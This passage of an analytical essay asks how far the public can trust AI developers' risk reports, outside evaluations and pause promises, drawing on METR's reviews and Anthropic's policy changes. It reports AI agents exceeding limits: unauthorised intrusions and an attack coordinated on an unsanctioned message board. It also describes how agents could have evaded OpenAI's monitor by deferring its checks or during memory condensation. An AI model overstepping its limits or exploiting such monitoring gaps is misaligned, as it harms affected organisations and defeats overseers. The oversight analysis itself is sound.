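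A record of accurate reports on weak models doesn't raise p, because loyal and disloyal developers would both call a harmless model harmless. In Sobel's model, a disloyal adviser gives something up by telling the truth on a small matter, so honesty there is at least weak evidence of loyalty. But a disloyal developer gives up nothing by reporting accurately until it has a model over the threshold.

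Unfavourable reports are better evidence, and Anthropic has made some. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, lists another disclosure, a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had access to sensitive resources. A developer that always chose the most reassuring account would have left these out. But no rating that Anthropic raised went above "low", so the admissions probably did it little harm. A disloyal developer might also make them if it expected a larger matter to come up later.

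### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already found problems with Anthropic's previous report, from February. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the report's evidence did not establish that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

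METR again gave a mixed assessment of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

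They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism matters most for the adviser model, because a developer that would have written "low" whether the risk was low or higher has told its readers little, even if it is sincere and correct.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic sent comments, METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions.

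In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. It nevertheless reports that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. In Sobel's model, the listener learns the state at the end of every period, whereas here people who had studied the evidence for weeks could not say for sure which side of the threshold the models had been on.

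### The test of OpenAI's monitoring

Developers also make claims about their safeguards, and METR tested one of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI uses an AI model to review what its agents do inside the company and flag signs of misalignment to staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks from 21 July looking for ways around this system. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

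*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions. When the test began, the monitor did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also did not run when an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which left about 10% of the eligible traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, unmonitored from May to July. Because the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, an agent could have delayed the monitor's checks indefinitely by continuing to work. The evaluators could not determine whether any agent had done so.

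OpenAI replied that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this, as Reuters noted in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). A week later, OpenAI described a system with several layers in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) and said it now monitored every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. Until someone tests the repairs, these replies are further reports from the same adviser.

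The test also shows that a developer's own information can be poor. If an OpenAI executive had said in June that the monitor covered almost everything the company's coding agents did, the executive would have been wrong but might well have believed it. Some OpenAI staff had found the memory gap before the evaluators arrived, so different employees could have given different answers.

### Whether anyone would discover a false report

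Behaviour that affects outsiders can become known without the developer's help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and published its own account on 4 August. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

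Problems that arise during training are harder to see from outside. OpenAI's agents once used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation company Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which appeared about six weeks after the period it covered.

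Events may never refute a claim that the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 1% a year when the true figure is 5%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance under the reported figure and a 95% chance under the true one. After ten such years, a listener's odds in favour of the false figure over the true one would rise by a factor of about 1.5, so she would trust the developer slightly more although it had misled her every year.

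It can also be hard to tell whether a mistaken report was a lie. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

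The July report looks like an honest error, since Anthropic gave a specific cause and corrected it within six weeks. But a dishonest developer that knew METR was about to receive the transcripts would also have had good reason to correct the report. To tell whether the error was honest, an investigator would need to know who had seen the missing transcripts before July. In either case, the outside review improved the report before METR started reading, because Anthropic found the gap while preparing for the review.

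Disputes about interpretation are harder to resolve. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that incidents of this kind were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of them motivated reasoning by the models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration was real, so the letter's fault lay in its interpretation of the facts, and a reader can't easily show that the company didn't believe that interpretation.

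### Evaluators inside the company

METR's reviews of the August report appeared more than two months after Anthropic had published it. A check that comes before anyone relies on a statement changes a disloyal developer's calculation. Let G be its gain from getting a false statement accepted, L its loss of future trust if someone exposes the lie, and e the probability of exposure. If exposure comes only after it has gone ahead, lying pays whenever

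G > eL.

With G = 10 and L = 4, it pays even if exposure is certain. If the check comes first, the developer gains nothing from a lie that the evaluator catches, so lying pays only if

(1 − e)G > eL.

With the same figures, a developer does better by being honest if the evaluator would catch more than 71% of false statements. For a decisive matter with G = 100, the evaluator would have to catch more than 96%.

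An evaluator who cannot deter every lie still makes a reassuring statement more reliable. If the evaluator never objects to a true statement, the term (1 − p) in the formula for threshold statements becomes (1 − p)(1 − e), where p is the developer's reputation and e is the share of false statements the evaluator catches. When the developer's reputation is 50%, an evaluator who catches 70% of false statements helps the listener as much as raising that reputation to 85%.

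Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like that of its employees, could provide such a check. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making it part of American law. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its results. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

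OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitor again, which could show whether the repairs work.

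| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | the internal risk report | any part of the review, or all of it |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | the internal risk report and extensive other private data | any non-public information, though METR can disclose that it did so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | selected models, training data and monitoring records | confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

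Anthropic has already used its right to redact. METR could freely publish its main conclusions in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word, so METR becomes a second adviser whose loyalty the public has to judge.

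Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

METR's findings are a partial answer, because an evaluator determined to please Anthropic would not have called the company's report far from adequate. But METR agreed each time that the risk was low, so none of its criticisms gave Anthropic a strong reason to stop. Nobody has yet seen how METR or Anthropic would handle a finding that gave such a reason. And an evaluator's early warning protects the public only if someone with the power to delay the model receives it in time.

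Evaluators also need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific safety claims. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. A single transcript could disprove that claim, but not a rating of "low".

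### A company is not one person

The adviser in Sobel's model has a single aim and knows what it is. A developer has thousands of employees, and those who write its risk report may be more candid than those who decide what to release. Outsiders therefore disagree about what kind of adviser a developer is, even when they agree on much of its record. Amodei answered Calvin's list of complaints with a list of commercially costly choices, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to a Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but suspects that circumstances forced several of them.

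Disagreement among staff makes a deliberate lie riskier. Suppose fifty employees have seen results that contradict a published report, and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 64%. A company can lower this chance by showing the results to fewer people. Embedded evaluators would give uneasy employees someone to talk to, but Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

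A developer can also deceive itself. Employees who have spent years on a model and believe their company is more careful than its rivals may sincerely read doubtful evidence as reassuring. By Sobel's definitions, they would deceive the public without lying.

Three of Anthropic's known errors in 2026 fit this explanation. The miscounted survey answer, the missed incident and the unnoticed classifier gap all seem to have made its models look safer than they were. If honest errors were equally likely to make models look safer or more dangerous, all three would make them look safer one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a slant. Reviewers also look harder for overlooked dangers than for exaggerated ones, which makes errors in this direction more likely to be found.

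The formula for threshold statements still applies to a developer that deceives itself, if p is the probability that it would recognise bad news and report it. But penalties for lying will not deter people who believe what they write. An evaluator with access to the same evidence and less reason to hope for a particular answer is more likely to correct them.

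## Promises to pause and the decision when it comes

Developers also promise to stop training a model, or delay its release, if their safeguards are not good enough. A developer would repeat the disloyal adviser's sequence if it kept its inexpensive safety commitments for years, earned trust by doing so, and then broke its promise to pause when pausing became expensive. Anthropic is a useful case because it has publicly revised its pause commitment since 2023 and delayed training a model in November 2026.

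### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more powerful models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

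Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and after each fourfold increase in the effective computing power used to train it. The tests were supposed to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.

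Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It held that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The commitment was easy to keep at the time, because Anthropic judged that its current model, Claude 2, was below the level that required the harder safeguards. But the company expected those requirements to become difficult constraints, possibly within a year or two.

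### How the promise changed

| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short | What it would do if rivals went ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | pause training or delay release | keep its own requirements, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | use temporary measures; if those failed, withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equally capable models until security was adequate | possibly lower its requirements |
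| 3.0, February 2026 | delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | follow its own, more modest plan |
| 3.4, July 2026 | as in 3.0, but "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | as in 3.0 |

Anthropic expanded the exception for rivals before it dropped the promise itself. In October 2024, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this second version also let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes this exception in a footnote and adds that the company would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

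In an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. But many people thought the pause commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following those recommendations alone. It kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by the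 most capable states to the industry recommendations.

Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. Suppose a developer would lose 5 units from bad publicity by admitting this honestly, and would expect to lose 10 from penalties by filing a false report. Honesty is then the better choice. If the admission also triggers a pause, and the developer loses another 35 from it, the total loss from honesty is 40 and the false report becomes the better choice. A strict promise can thus make a developer's reports less reliable unless someone else can check them.

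But an honest report achieves less if the developer continues anyway. Williams and Freund expect that a pause would attract far more attention than a report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk and explains why it is proceeding.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It no longer has to wait if it stops believing it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

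Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. The company says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that situation.

The promises also depend on how Anthropic defines the threshold for automating research, which it revised in April and July 2026. The July version excludes cases where AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling in the rate of progress, but from a different baseline and on a broader measure of capability. These details could determine whether the company has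 promised to pause.

Other developers had already made some of their commitments conditional. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

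### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model. News reports differed on what it had delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the model's public release. The title of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also refers to the release, but the article says that Anthropic had pushed back training.

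Amodei's essay settles the question, because in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that Anthropic moved the model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. The confusion may have arisen because the essay also describes two separate delays. Anthropic had postponed the general release of new models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of another model while it improved monitoring.

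Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the training mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

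Anthropic had delayed models before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. In the summer of 2026, the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI also paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Altman acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

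Even a company that cared only about profit might stop training after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The November delay is somewhat better evidence of commitment because, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong.

### What the delay cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

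Investors did not appear to see it as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports, and ABC News put the gain at 15.9% by the close. Other news could explain some of the rise, such as rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. But if a company expects such an announcement to raise its share price, it has a reason to make one whether or not it cares about safety.

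Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposed that legislation require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model in this way, more than four times as long as Anthropic's trial.

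### Critics and defenders

Häggström (2026) expresses dismay at the shorter period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. He now thinks the proposal is closer to 85, and that the driver needs to stop. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total only twelve weeks.

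Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a false claim made so publicly would probably lead someone inside the company to expose it.

RogerDearnaley, also commenting there, pointed to the reassigned staff and other costly steps as evidence that Anthropic was serious. Mowshowitz had already doubted that all of Anthropic's costly choices were voluntary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he considers the safety standard the company is setting for the industry badly inadequate.

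### A moderately important decision

For an AI developer, the decisive matter might be whether to release a finished model that is likely to give it a large lead, when its own tests have shown that the safeguards are inadequate and its rivals are not pausing. If the company held the model back, it could lose its position in the industry.

The November decision was smaller. The next model did not yet exist, so Anthropic gave up no finished product, and it could keep selling its current models and doing research. The delay also had a provisional end date. It did not test the old promise, which Anthropic had already withdrawn. Amodei presented the delay as a standard the company had chosen for itself.

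But six weeks is not trivial in a close race, and a moderately important matter can reveal more about an adviser than a trivial one. In the earlier example with matters of weight 1, 4 and 10, the listener learned nothing from the first report but much from the second.

Afterimage, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reasoned much as Sobel would. Afterimage did not expect Amodei to announce a mostly fake pause now, because Anthropic would lose its remaining trust and gain very little. Afterimage thought the time for a fake pause would be within a few months of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). On that view, an honest delay in 2026 is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do later.

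### How much trust a delay should earn

A developer is *committed* if it would accept a large loss to keep the public safe, and *opportunistic* if it would accept only losses that it expected to recover in trust, sales or political support. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a member of the public starts with even odds between the two and thinks that 90% of committed developers would make a delay like Anthropic's. By Bayes' rule, the delay's effect on her trust depends on what share of opportunistic developers she thinks would do the same, which is the point in dispute.

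| Share of opportunists that would make the delay | Trust afterwards, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 90% | 97% |

For example, if she starts at even odds and 60% of opportunists would delay, her trust rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If only 10% would delay, it rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

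Many opportunists would probably have made this delay. A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it wants to protect them from thieves anyway. Better alignment also makes a model more useful to customers. Amodei writes that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and a newly elected Congress was about to take up AI regulation. However, the delay took time and moved engineers away from building models. Still, the 60% row seems closer to the truth than the 10% row, so the delay should raise trust only modestly.

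A critic could reasonably trust Anthropic less after the announcement. Suppose she thinks half of all committed developers would stop altogether rather than accept so short a delay. The other half would do what Anthropic did, compared with 60% of opportunists, so her trust would fall from 50% to about 45%. Häggström and Anthropic's defenders can agree on all the facts about the delay and still draw opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what a committed developer would do.

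Outside checks could change these figures. If evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had postponed a training run it was ready to start, fewer opportunists could pass that check. If Anthropic extended the delay in January at a real commercial cost, that would also be stronger evidence than the announcement.

### A promise can change before it falls due

A developer can sincerely promise to pause and later fail to do so. A company that promised in 2023 to pause, and intended to, has not lied by Sobel's definition if it changed its mind in 2026. Its reasons may have changed, or different people may now be in charge.

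A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it in time. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, customers learn in every period whether the firm did what it announced. But a developer that rewrites its pause commitment before a dangerous AI model arrives may never break a promise, however little it was willing to give up, and a listener who counts only broken promises would miss this.

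She can treat the withdrawal as evidence. Suppose she thinks 40% of committed developers and 80% of opportunists would have dropped the promise as Anthropic did. Her trust then falls from 50% to 33%. If the November delay is as strong evidence as in the 60% row, it raises her trust only to 43%.

Someone who never believed the promise has less to reconsider. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. Losing the pause commitment was their main concern at first, but they grew more positive about the new policy as they studied it.

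By revising its policy openly, Anthropic also gave the public notice, which a disloyal adviser never does. Garbo's German controllers had no warning of the lie he was preparing. Anyone who read Anthropic's policy in February 2026 knew that the company might continue in a dangerous race, and could demand a law or better safeguards before the company had to decide.

### When a loyal developer would refuse to pause

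Unlike the loyal adviser in Sobel's game, who has no reason to lie on the decisive matter, a loyal developer may have a reason not to pause, because pausing could let a more careless rival take the lead.

RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic with an example in which AI has roughly an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if another company does. Suppose that a pause would raise the first figure to 90% but would cost Anthropic its lead with probability m. After a pause, the overall chance of a good result is

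0.9(1 − m) + 0.6m = 0.9 − 0.3m.

This is better than 0.8 only if m is below one third. A developer that cares only about a good result should therefore continue if its chance of losing its lead is above one third. If its own quick development had only a 50% chance of going well, it should pause whatever the value of m, because even a rival would have a better chance of success.

Several developers may each think they are the careful one. All of them would then continue, even if each would prefer that they all paused. Outsiders cannot easily check their reasoning, since m and the chances of a good result are matters of judgement, and an opportunist can make the same argument without believing it.

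A refusal to pause would therefore be much weaker evidence of disloyalty than a false report of test results. Worry about rivals may explain why a developer carries on, but it doesn't change what the tests found. If 70% of committed developers and all opportunists would refuse in some situation, a refusal lowers trust in a developer only from 50% to 41%.

### When there may be no later period

Reputation restrains a disloyal adviser only while he expects to need it again. A developer that thought its next model would decide the AI race might care little about the public's future trust. If the model caused a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to punish the developer. Few students in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment saved their lie for a final period, but a developer may have spent years preparing for that period, and the students had not.

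The public would then need some other way to make a developer pause. Anthropic originally committed to keeping its finances ready for a pause, which was one attempt to make pausing affordable before the decision came. Its governance commitments in version 3.4 do not include that commitment.

A law could take away some of developers' choice about whether to pause. CyberScoop reports that Amodei has suggested two ways for the government to slow AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of more capable models until their safeguards improve to match. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

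If the law applied to every American developer, a company that paused would be less likely to lose its lead, so m would fall. A committed developer would have less reason to refuse, and an opportunist would have to stop too, so the public would not need to know which kind it was dealing with. But regulators would still depend on accurate information about each model, and the law would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, which limits how long a pause could last without an international agreement.
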